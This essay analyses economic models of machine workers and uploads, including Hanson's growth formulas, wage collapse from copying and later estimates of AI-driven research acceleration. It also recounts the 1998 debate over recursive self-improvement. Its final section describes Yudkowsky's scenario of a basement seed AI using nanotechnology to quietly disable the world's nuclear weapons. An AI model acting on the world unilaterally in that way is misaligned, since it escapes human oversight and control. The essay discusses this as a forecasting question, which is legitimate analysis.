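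In September 1998, Hanson called the trend the strongest case he had heard for "something like a 'singularity'", by which he meant a great acceleration of growth. But he said that a theoretical model of the next big change would give him a lot more confidence. His best guess was that uploads or AIs would cause that change by removing the limit set by the supply of human workers.

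## What machine workers would do to growth, wages and population

Hanson (1994) wrote about uploads in *If Uploads Come First*, four years before he fitted his growth modes. He compared making an upload to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. Researchers would need good models of the brain's small parts, such as cells and synapses, and a way to record how those parts connect in one particular person, but they would not need to know how the whole brain thinks. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing a mind from scratch was harder, so he thought uploads might come first.

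He expected copying to have the most dramatic consequences. A child needs about twenty years of care and schooling before starting work, but a copy of an upload has all the original's skills immediately. The number of uploads could therefore grow as fast as factories could make computers to run them, if somebody paid for the computers.

### The lawyer and her copies

Hanson imagined an upload who practices contract law and does not care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, who would have to find her own job and start without the original's possessions. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the money for her own hardware and repay it.

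Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and a machine copy of a lawyer needs $3,000 a year for electricity, repairs and loan payments, plus $2,000 to find life worthwhile. The first copies earn $95,000 more than they need. Each copy has the same reason to copy itself as the original had, so copying continues until competition lowers the wage to about $5,000. Human lawyers must then compete at that wage, which may not cover their food and housing.

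Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, a few willing ones could supply all the lawyers anyone wanted to hire. Uploads could keep wages up only by agreeing to make fewer copies. Hanson thought some families of copies might do this, for example to recover the cost of expensive training.

He also expected selection to change what uploads wanted. The uploads willing to work for the least would make the most copies, and the copies would inherit their values almost exactly. Soon most uploads would value life even when it was hard or short, and would not much mind shutting down a copy who ran out of money. Selection would favor whatever earned a family of copies the most in the long run, including rest that kept them productive, so uploads would not become as poor as possible.

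The cost of running a mind sets the floor for wages, and judging by Hanson's figures, that cost could be low. He described an upload with a human-shaped body 7 millimeters tall that would use 16 watts and think and move about 260 times faster than a person. He thought billions of them could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. That would be hard to provide, since even a billion would use 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors.

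The argument about wages also applies to copied minds that were never human. The owner of an AI program that could practice law would keep adding copies as long as each one earned more than it cost.

### The growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put machine workers of either kind into a standard growth model. Machines can help workers or replace them. Carriages made horses more useful, for instance, and cars later took over the horses' work. Hanson wanted a model in which computers could do both. The production function is

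Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where

- *Y* is world product;
- *A* is the general level of technology;
- *L* is labor, the sum of human labor *H* and the labor *U* of machines that can replace people;
- *M* is ordinary computers, which help workers but cannot replace them;
- *K* is all other capital, including factories, roads and education;
- *α*, *β* and *γ* measure how strongly output responds to each input, so that 1% more labor raises output by *α*%.

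Hanson chose values for *α*, *β* and *γ* that add up to less than 1, so output less than doubles when labor and all kinds of capital double.

To get a growth rate, write g_Y for the yearly growth of *Y*, g_A and g_H for the growth of *A* and *H*, and *c* for the rate at which computer prices fall. With a constant interest rate, *K* grows as fast as output. Computers keep getting cheaper, so investors add them faster, at the rate g_Y + c. While machine workers are too expensive to build, labor grows only with the human population, and

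g_Y = (g_A + α g_H + γ c)/(1 − β − γ).

Once machine workers are worth building, investors buy them until one more earns the same as one more ordinary computer. Labor then also grows at g_Y + c, and the formula becomes

g_Y = (g_A + (α + γ) c)/(1 − α − β − γ).

Human population growth has dropped out, because people are no longer the scarce input.

Hanson set *α* at 0.25, *β* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.02. He let population grow by 1.5% a year and technology by 1%, and had computer prices halve every two years, which makes *c* about 34.7%. Without machine workers, growth is

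(1% + 0.375% + 0.693%)/0.48 = 4.3%.

With them, it is

(1% + 9.36%)/0.23 = 45%.

The top of the fraction is five times larger and the bottom is about half as large, which together give the tenfold rise. (These are continuous rates. Growth at 45% compounds to 57% over a full year.)

| Case | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers | 45% | 18 months |
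| Machine workers, with 5% of output going to human-only jobs | 31% | 27 months |
| Machine workers, *α*, *β* and *γ* all 20% higher | 152% | under 6 months |
| Machine workers, computer prices halving every four years | 25% | 34 months |
| Machine workers, computer prices constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

The third row covers jobs that only people can do, perhaps because customers value being served by a human. In the fourth row, Hanson slowed general technological progress so that growth without machine workers stayed the same.

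The last two rows put other assumptions about computer prices into Hanson's formula. If computers stopped getting cheaper, the steady growth rate with machine workers would be no higher than his figure without them. In this version of the model, growth speeds up because machine labor gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and it stays faster only as long as computer prices keep falling.

### When technology improves with experience

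Hanson's main model assumes that technological progress doesn't depend on how fast the economy grows. In October 1998, Doug Bailey, a member of the Extropians list, suggested that a model in which growth itself improves technology might suit AI better. Hanson replied that such models allow much more variation in growth rates and that economists agree less about how to build them. He wanted to avoid being accused of contriving the large speed-up.

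He did work out one example. General technology improves with everything the economy has ever produced, raised to a power *φ*, and computer prices fall as experience with computers builds up, with a power *ψ*. Steady growth is then

g_Y = α g_H/(1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ)).

With *φ* at 0.23 and *ψ* at 0.89, the world economy doubles every 16 years, as before. But the denominator is only 0.088, and each percentage point of output that moves from human labor to computers subtracts 0.091 from it. A shift of 0.9 points, which lowers *α* from 0.25 to 0.241, cuts the doubling time to 13 months. In the main model, the same shift cuts it only to 14 years.

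If *α* falls to 0.24, the denominator becomes negative, so no steady growth rate exists and growth keeps accelerating hyperbolically. This result is too sensitive to its inputs to use as a forecast, since nobody can measure such shares and exponents to within a percentage point. But it does support Hanson's description of the 45% figure as conservative, if one accepts that machines can do people's jobs and keep getting cheaper.

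### Wages, population and ownership

In the main model, investors build another machine worker as long as the wage covers its cost. Wages therefore fall with computer prices, halving every two years, so a $32,000 salary would drop to $1,000 in a decade. Over the same ten years, world product grows about 90-fold and the number of machine workers nearly 2,900-fold, so output per worker falls to 1/32 of its starting level. Hanson called this Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to outgrow the means of supporting it.

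Jobs that only people could do would affect wages much more than growth. If people still earned 5% of output from such jobs, their pay would eventually rise along with world product per person, at about 30% a year.

Machines would take over some jobs before others, so Hanson also ranked all jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. At first, computers do the few jobs where people have the smallest advantage. Computers make workers in the other jobs more productive, and human wages rise. As computers get cheaper, they take over jobs further up the ranking. If people's advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices.

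In Hanson's example, people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job one quarter of the way up. For machines to go from doing 25% of jobs to 75%, output per person has to rise ninefold relative to the cost of a computer. Computer prices that halve every two years provide a factor of four in four years, and growth in output per person of 22% a year provides the rest. Human wages fall by a quarter over those four years, even though output per person more than doubles. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, the same change would take about six years.

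How people fare then depends on what they own. A person with a constant share of the world's capital would be 90 times richer after ten years of 45% growth, while someone who lived only on wages could starve. In the 1994 essay, Hanson advised readers to spread their savings across mutual funds and real estate and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. But many people have no savings to spread, and the trade works only if people make it early, because nobody will pay much for a share of wages that are already collapsing.

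Hanson preferred taxing uploads to banning them, because a ban would probably only delay them until another country built them. By then, computers would be cheaper and the change more sudden. After ten years of 45% growth, a tax of 2% of world product would give each human about one and a half times the average income at the start of that period. Whether people would receive it would depend on politics, and Hanson admitted that governments often fail to find deals that benefit everyone. He also noted that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take from poor uploads and give to relatively rich humans.

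Several Extropians asked who would own the machines. When Joe Jenkins asked why the model assumed slavery, Hanson answered in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that it did not, and that slavery would not affect his results. This is true of growth and wages, because investors would get the same return from a machine they owned as from one that repaid a loan. Mike Lorrey objected that it does matter who gets the income, since people who owned the machines could live like aristocrats on unpaid labor. He thought this arrangement would be preferable, at least at first. Hanson had warned in 1994 that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise, because groups that live separately or in bondage are most likely to revolt.

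Yudkowsky set aside his own objections and referred Hanson to a paper by Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. He quoted Gubrud's argument that fully automated military production would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable, because each side would feel pressure to strike first. Hanson's model does not include governments or armies, so it cannot be used to assess this risk. If economies doubled every 18 months, a country with a small lead in growth could also build a large military advantage within a few years.

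### Factories, land and energy

The model assumes that machines are ready to work as soon as somebody pays for them, but machines take time to build, and a shortage can raise their price. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that prices have risen for memory chips and other data center inputs. But a constant delay would not change the 45% figure. If every machine took a year to build, investors would demand a higher return and own fewer machines at any given date, but the number of machines would grow at the same rate. Delays matter more during the transition and could make it much slower than the formula suggests.

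The model also has no explicit land or energy. It allows for them indirectly, since *α*, *β* and *γ* add up to only 0.77, and one can read the missing 0.23 as the share of inputs in fixed supply. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025), a review of the economics, puts the actual share of natural resources below 5%. With a land share of 5% and technology growing at 1% a year, its formula gives steady growth of 20% a year once machines can do all the work, compared with 1.5% before. Unlike Hanson's result, this one does not require computers to get cheaper, because so little of the economy depends on the fixed input.

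A share that is 5% today could become large later. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew with output at 45% a year, it would match that rate in about 19 years. Land and energy would therefore probably not prevent explosive growth, but they could end it within a few decades unless machines became far more efficient or moved into space. If land and energy became a bottleneck, their share of output would rise, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people or machines found ways to use them better.

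### What later economists conclude

Like Hanson, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would greatly speed up growth. This holds under almost any standard assumptions, even if humans still did the research. They also find that labor's share of output would probably fall towards zero. They credit Hanson with observing that this does not require sudden progress in AI. If machines can do all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying.

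Trammell and Korinek are much less sure than Hanson that wages would fall. Hanson's machine workers are perfect substitutes for people, so one more machine does exactly what one more person would. If machines are only good substitutes, people keep some advantages, and a growing stock of machines makes those advantages more valuable. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, technology improves only machines and land gets 5% of output. Wages in that model rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20, which is far above the present elasticity that economists usually estimate, 1 or less. But wages could fall if investors moved capital out of the equipment people work with and into robots.

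Trammell and Korinek point out that people still spend a lot on horses, and that economic theory cannot predict how much they will pay for human child care, sport or religious services. Even if wages rose, they would make up a shrinking share of total income, so owning capital would still matter more than having a job.

The effects of automating research are less certain than those of automating production. Across the economy, the number of researchers has had to grow about three times as fast as technology. On that estimate, automating research alone would not keep growth exponential without a growing population. Returns to research may be higher in AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two feedback loops, in which progress in one field speeds up research in others and higher output pays for more research.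 In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning explosive growth, within six years.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked how strong the loop inside AI research is now. In their model, it sustains itself only if the product of three numbers is above 1:

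- how much better algorithms get when research effort rises by 1%, which they put at about 1%;
- how much a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the capabilities of AI models, which they put at about 6.5% on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- how much more capable models add to research effort.

The product reaches 1 if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, which gives a product of about 0.6. At that value, as with Yudkowsky's *r*, an initial gain grows to about two and a half times its size and stops. The 9% comes partly from engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could be well off, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

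Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might get much better at AI research without improving as much at most other work. The research loop could then accelerate while the economy hardly changed. Davidson and colleagues count their six years from a point when research is already automated, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

### The effect on output so far

On 9 November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* how much AI had added to the American economy. Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centers had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, that spending was above trend by 1.3% of GDP. The extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because three quarters of it went to imports. Including the effect of the stock market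 boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

These figures are increases in the level of output, not in its yearly growth rate, and they measure the effect of spending on AI. They leave out any increase in workers' productivity from AI, which is the effect that matters in Hanson's model. Furman thinks the signs of higher productivity are "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, also find small effects on productivity, and small and mixed effects on jobs.

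Hanson's model gives little extra growth while machines do few jobs, so these findings do not refute it. They do limit the share of jobs that machines can already be doing in his model. If that share were a quarter, his formula would give steady growth of about 8% a year, well over twice the actual rate.

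## Does greater intelligence mean faster progress? The 1998 dispute

In Hanson's main growth model, machines take over people's jobs, but the machines that become computer engineers don't make computers improve any faster. Vinge and Yudkowsky thought that such machines would speed up the improvement of computers and that this feedback could drive a singularity. Hanson argued against them in September 1998, a few weeks before he announced the model, first in his comment on Vinge's essay and then in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on the Extropians list.

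### An engineer who gets 1% smarter

Hanson reduced Vinge's claim about speed to the statement that "smarter entities reproduce even smarter entities faster". He thought some people who believed it were picturing a single engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter. If intelligence shortens every mental task, and the next 1% is always equally hard, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If the first 1% takes a year, the second takes 1/1.01 of a year, and each later step is shorter by the same factor, so the infinite series adds up to 101 years.

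Hanson objected to the assumption that the task stays equally hard, because an engineer would make the easiest improvements first. Students get smarter and learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but they improve more and more slowly. If each 1% improvement is 1% harder than the one before, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra intelligence, and the engineer keeps improving by 1% a year.

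He also gave two examples. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design at the same time. The IQ example is weak evidence about feedback, since hardly any of those people used their added intelligence to look for ways to raise IQ. The chip example is stronger evidence, because engineers use each generation of chips to design the next.

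Hanson's other objection came from growth economics. A one-time drop in the cost of thinking, whether from greater intelligence or a faster clock speed, makes some kinds of production cheaper and raises world product once. For example, an economy that grows at 3% a year and becomes 20% more productive overnight moves about six years ahead of its old path. A century later, it is still six years ahead and still growing at 3%.

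That is right for most work, such as legal services, but research is different because it produces growth. If researchers become twice as productive, technology improves twice as fast, as long as discoveries get no harder. So this objection also depends on how quickly research gets harder. Hanson allowed that growth might speed up as the world economy got larger. But that would have been happening for thousands of years, so he didn't see it as a reason to expect anything faster than a continuation of the historical acceleration.

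### More's surge

Max More doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. He granted that people could easily make such an AI run faster, but argued that it would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower minds to cooperate. He thought that a few of these fast minds would make little difference, and that millions working together would bring impressively swift improvements but no radical break.

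Waiting for experiments limits the speed of research. Suppose a five-year project consists of four years of thinking and one year of experiments. Researchers who think a thousand times faster would finish it in a year and a day or two, and thinking a million times faster would save only another day or two. The project can go at most five times faster, unless the researchers also find ways to manage with fewer experiments.

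More also pointed out that humans already had human-level intelligence and that cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. He saw no reason why a single fast AI should do better than a community of people dividing up a problem, unless it had fundamentally better ideas. The scientists' failure is weak evidence about AI, because they had been at work for only a few decades and could not redesign their subjects' brains.

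In More's view, even a superintelligence would need money and people's help to change the world, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the organizations it dealt with. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work. He remarked that computer scientists find the idea of an overnight transformation more natural than economists do. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. He concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity", using "singularity" to mean a nearly vertical rise in progress.

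### Vinge's answer

Vinge hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer, but he expected a fast one. He argued by analogy with the step from natural selection to human thought. Before humans, life adapted through natural selection, in which the real world tests every variation. People can simulate an outcome in their heads and drop a bad idea without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He thought computers would run such simulations much faster than brains do, and that progress would speed up accordingly.

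On 7 September, Hanson interpreted this to mean that progress speeds up when the processors producing it get faster, and he thought history contradicted that in two ways. Growth had accelerated enormously from a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, even though human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Over the last century, computers had become much faster, but growth had hardly accelerated.

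Hal Finney replied the same evening that there was presumably a threshold of power below which simulation tools might have no noticeable effect and above which they might have a large one. He mentioned comparing the total power of the world's computers with that of its brains. Suppose computers start with a thousandth of humanity's problem-solving power and double every two years. After ten years they have added 3% to the total, which nobody would notice in the growth figures. After twenty years they have doubled it, and soon the total itself doubles about every two years.

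If computers were still below such a threshold in 1998, their failure to speed up growth proves little. Hanson answered that even a doubling every two years might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Finney also suggested that economic growth might become the wrong measure, because laboratories would produce ideas faster than society could adopt them. Hanson replied that people had always had many more ideas than they could carry out.

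Yudkowsky gave a blunter answer the next day. He argued that faster computers had made no difference because computers weren't intelligent, and that speed would matter once they were. All else being equal, he wrote, progress is proportional to processor speed if either problem-solving is the main bottleneck or machines can build things as fast as they think. Max More had questioned both conditions. Yudkowsky relied on nanotechnology to meet the second, and took Eric Drexler's word that it was possible.

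### Which comparisons count

Yudkowsky had also posted his own model on 7 September, in which a seed AI gets stuck for a while and then rises rapidly past the human level. Hanson asked the next day what this was based on, if not an analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. He argued that if being smart means knowing and being able to do a lot, as a six-year-old would say, people are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of 100,000 years ago. Most of that growth had come from small improvements, and whole economies had improved together. He asked why an isolated seed AI would find a very long run of large, easy improvements when this had not happened before.

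Yudkowsky replied an hour later that he had designed the thing and was explaining how he thought it would work. He wrote that no mind in nature redesigns itself, and that he still expected sudden leaps separated by long halts. He saw the same pattern in the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, and in AI research, which he described as a few big successes, such as neural networks and EURISKO, among a great many useless failures.

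On 10 September, Hanson observed that these were analogies after all, and he disputed them. He argued that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen insights, somebody could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This was far from true, so he concluded that expertise must consist largely of small insights that take years to collect. Lenat, EURISKO's author, had decided that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and he had turned to collecting small pieces of knowledge for his CYC project.

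Hanson also argued that some things in nature do improve themselves, since a culture can change what it teaches its young. Past breakthroughs had raised growth rates without a sudden jump in levels. The Cro-Magnon population, for instance, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. He thought that history pointed to another rise in the growth rate, but that it gave little support to "AI gods in a few weeks".

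Yudkowsky answered that anyone who looks at a short enough period will miss the big wins, because they are rare. This explains why recent history contains few of them, but it doesn't show that the earlier ones were fast on a human timescale. John Clark, another list member, had a better reply to Hanson. He asked what happens if AI needs a billion small insights but the rate of discovery increases astronomically. The size of the steps doesn't determine how quickly they follow one another. Hanson wanted to hear why the rate would increase that much, but put the question off because he was still trying to keep the discussion on Vinge's ideas.

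### Measuring intelligence and speed

Hal Finney also questioned Yudkowsky's story, in which each machine designs a better one, by asking what the new machine would be better at. He argued that if the only answer was designing the next machine, the improvement would be meaningless, so it had to be measured by some outside standard. He suggested IQ tests for the early stages.

After giving up on Vinge, Hanson returned to Yudkowsky on 17 September and asked for his best argument for "explosive growth", by which Hanson meant sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy. He listed processes Yudkowsky might accept as fair comparisons, including the evolution of the biosphere, the domestication of animals, the growth of cities and the progress of science.

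Yudkowsky accepted none of them. He called reasoning by analogy worthless, even when it favored his side, and wrote that he neither knew nor cared about world economic growth. He hypothesized that an intelligence roughly five times the human level would very quickly develop nanotechnology and reach billions of times human intelligence. He held that only people with technical knowledge could follow the valid reasons for thinking this the most likely outcome. He added that his theory was advanced enough "to disprove, but not to prove".

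Hanson replied that "billions of times" had no clear meaning, because computers were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn, and speed by the rate of economic growth. He said Yudkowsky should offer other measures if he rejected these, and should explain what he meant by "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining".

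Hanson was right that a claim about speed needs units, but his units don't fit the case well. In his growth model, once people can copy minds cheaply, the wages of machine workers keep falling even though each worker remains as capable as before, so an individual's income no longer tracks ability. A seed AI would show up in economic growth only after it began to affect production, and it might have been improving in a laboratory for some time before that. The time that machines take to solve a fixed set of hard research problems would have been a better measure for Yudkowsky's claim, and would also have served as an answer to Finney.

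### Two readings of Moore's law

On 18 September, Hanson discussed the series in *Staring into the Singularity* that reaches infinite speed after four years. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He thought it could mean that hardware improves in proportion either to the thinking power of all humanity and its computers or to the thinking power devoted to hardware research.

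If all of humanity counts, computers should have been improving for as long as the population had been growing, and about three times faster once it had tripled after 1930. Neither had happened. (Hanson's original message lacks a "not" here, which a later copy restores.) If only hardware research counts, the doubling time should have shortened in proportion as the industry added engineers over half a century. Hanson thought it had not, and asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of engineers next year would halve the doubling time.

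Damien Sullivan added that the engineers behind the existing trend already used each chip to design a faster one, and he didn't think they could have built current chips without the earlier ones. This feedback had so far produced exponential growth, and he saw no reason for it to become explosive.

Yudkowsky defended the positive feedback behind the series, but not its numbers. He argued that once technology can raise intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made. He thought anyone who worked with positive feedback, from evolutionary biologists to marketers of competing standards, would agree that such feedback speeds things up and pushes them to extremes. He was also confident because he thought he could have a superhuman AI running within five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project. He expected the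 singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

Yudkowsky had called the series a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson objected that it might be far too optimistic in other ways, and could not serve as a lower limit until Yudkowsky had dealt with them. Yudkowsky declined to provide equations, writing that he could fake a graph from EURISKO's results and past trends, but it would be "a statistical lie". That is a respectable reason for not giving a precise forecast, but equations can also show which assumption a conclusion depends on, and a very simple one is enough here.

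Hanson was claiming less than Yudkowsky's replies suggest. On 21 September, Hanson told Clark that he didn't necessarily disagree that very fast change could happen, if "could" meant a chance above one in a thousand. He objected to the quality of the arguments. Clark had imagined biologists suddenly learning the language in which genes specify bodies, and changing the world beyond recognition in perhaps 20 years. Hanson replied that it takes 20 years just to raise a new kind of human and see how the adult turns out. On 27 September, he denied having ruled out a singularity, but said its supporters had neither made clear what it was nor given a coherent argument for it.

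### How much harder each step gets

Yudkowsky's feedback and Hanson's rising difficulty fit into the same calculation. Suppose that each step doubles the speed at which researchers work, that the first step takes two years, and that each step requires *d* times as much work as the one before. The researchers do that work twice as fast, so each step takes *d*/2 times as long as the last. If *d* is below 2, the total is finite:

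2 + 2(*d*/2) + 2(*d*/2)² + … = 4/(2 − *d*) years.

| *d* | First four steps, in years | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | infinite |
| 2.1 | 2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 | 25 years | infinite |
| 4 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2,046 years | infinite |

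Yudkowsky's original series is the case where *d* is 1. When *d* is 2, growth is merely exponential, as Sullivan expected. When *d* is 4, speed rises linearly, by half its starting value each year.

Every row of the table has positive feedback, and in every row but the first, improvements get harder, so neither fact can settle the dispute by itself. Yudkowsky needed *d* to be below 2, and Hanson needed it to be 2 or more. If *d* is close to 2, however, which of them is right makes little practical difference for a long time. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take 16 years if *d* is 1.9 and 25 years if it is 2.1.

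The value of *d* can also change from one doubling to the next. Suppose it is 1 for the first five doublings and 4 after that. Speed rises 32-fold in just under four years, but then each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the next five take nearly eight years. People living through this would probably call it a surge. If *d* instead began above 2 and later fell below it, they would see something like Yudkowsky's long bottleneck and sudden leap.

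### Estimates of the difficulty

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published the figures that Hanson had asked for in 1998. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, they calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Hanson was right that the design tasks had become much harder. But chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 1.15 times as many researchers as the one before (the 21st root of 18). With *d* at 1.15, the series still reaches infinity, after 4.7 years instead of four.

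A count of researchers leaves out the better design tools that Sullivan had mentioned, and including them would raise *d*. But to raise it to 2, the tools would have had to make each engineer more than 100,000 times as productive. Hanson's best example therefore doesn't rule out a runaway. For chips, More's objection is stronger than Hanson's, because faster thinking would do much less to speed up building factories and testing new processes.

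The economy as a whole looks very different. If the number of researchers has to grow about three times as fast as technology, as Trammell and Korinek report, each doubling of technology takes about 8 (2³) times as many researchers as the last. If better technology made researchers faster in the same proportion, *d* would be 8, and progress would slow sharply without more researchers.

Estimates of *d* for AI research fall on both sides of 2. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) considered how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. They used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, which corresponds to values of *d* from 5.7 down to 1.2, with 1.8 in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues expect 1% more research effort to improve algorithms by about 1%, which makes *d* almost exactly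 2.

Even a *d* of 1.8 would lead to runaway progress only if research sped up in proportion to improvements in software. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes research only about 1.5 times as fast. If each step requires twice as much work as the last but research is only 1.5 times as fast, each step takes a third longer. The result depends heavily on how much AI helps researchers, which has been changing quickly.

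### How much AI helps researchers

In early September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its own research. Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time that faster progress was creating new dangers. Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

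OpenAI gave more detailed figures on 18 November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that when staff gave its AI agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

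Estimating research speed from a success rate requires assumptions. If all research consisted of tasks like these, failed attempts took no time and nobody had to check the results, agents that did 46% of the work would leave people with 54% of it. Research would then be about 1.9 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times in March. The real gain is probably smaller, because people do have to check results and much research takes far longer than four hours. The tasks that agents do badly also take up a larger share of people's time as agents take over the rest.

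On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. All the forecasters who wrote the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed. Before the update, the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave even odds of its arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

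Both sets of figures concern how fast researchers work, but progress also depends on how much work each improvement takes. If AI doubles researchers' speed while the next doubling of ability takes twice as much work, progress continues at its old pace, much as chips kept improving at the same rate while the industry hired 18 times as many researchers. The forecast for 2027 doesn't require runaway progress either, because roughly the present pace might be enough to produce AI that can replace the best researchers. The value of *d* would matter most after that, when the number of human researchers no longer limited the pace of the work.

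## One project or the whole economy

An estimate of how quickly research speeds up does not show whether one project or the whole economy would get the results. Mitchell Porter, who also commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, suggested sorting singularity scenarios into a matrix, with an axis for each question on which they differ. Two axes separate most of the authors here. One is speed, meaning whether the change takes a few years at most or many decades. The other is locality, meaning whether one project leaves the rest of the world behind.

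| | One project leaves the rest behind | Gains spread through the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Yudkowsky's seed AI; Vinge's arms race | Hanson's next growth mode; Vinge's hard takeoff in a network of small processors |
| **Slow** | Nobody's main forecast, though Sandberg considered it | More's surge; Vinge's "Metaman" |

Some of these placements are approximate. Vinge's network could cover the whole world and still act as a single mind. Good belongs in the top row, but he never said enough to place him in a particular column.

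Hanson doubted that a local explosion would happen, but he still expected rapid change. His growth modes point to a world economy that doubles every few weeks. Living through this might at first feel much like Yudkowsky's scenario, but the two would differ in who owned the results. In Hanson's scenario, a person with a small share of the world's capital would get richer along with the economy, while in Yudkowsky's everything would depend on what the winner chose to do.

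### The case for a single winner

A local explosion needs a project that can keep growing with little outside help. Software seems well suited to this, because a program that rewrites itself needs only computers, electricity and time. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky hoped to run the decisive version of a seed AI on machines in his institute's basement, or else to rent a supercomputer for a few days for a couple of million dollars. If neither was powerful enough, the team would keep researching until a better supercomputer became available.

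The AI would then need a way to act on the physical world. Yudkowsky also wanted a nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, since an AI only somewhat more intelligent than people might have trouble renting one without attracting attention. In 2000 he thought a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins would probably be enough. He expected the AI to use these to develop full molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. Its tiny machines would quietly copy themselves until, probably a few hours later, enough existed to disable the world's nuclear weapons. He added that he was no expert on nanotechnology and could be "totally off base".

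Most of the case for locality rests on that guess. An AI that could make anything from raw materials would need no suppliers, customers or bank. Without that ability, it would have to buy chips and electricity from people who could refuse to sell, raise their prices or ask what it wanted them for. Even under the plan, the project would have depended on many people, including its volunteers and its new AI industry, until the last step made it self-sufficient.

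Bostrom (1998) had described something similar for uploads in *Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument*. He started from Eric Drexler's sketch of a sugar-cube-sized computer with a million times the processing power of a brain. An upload running on it would live through more than two thousand years in one day. Uploads who controlled a molecular laboratory would not have to wait for people to carry out their experiments. Given enough raw materials, they could build bigger computers, and machines to fetch more materials, within 24 hours.

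Under these conditions, even a one-day lead would put a project two thousand years of thought ahead of its rival. But Bostrom's argument begins in a world that already has both uploading and general-purpose nanotechnology, and by the time both have been developed, several groups might have them. His argument therefore supports a fast change better than it supports a single winner.

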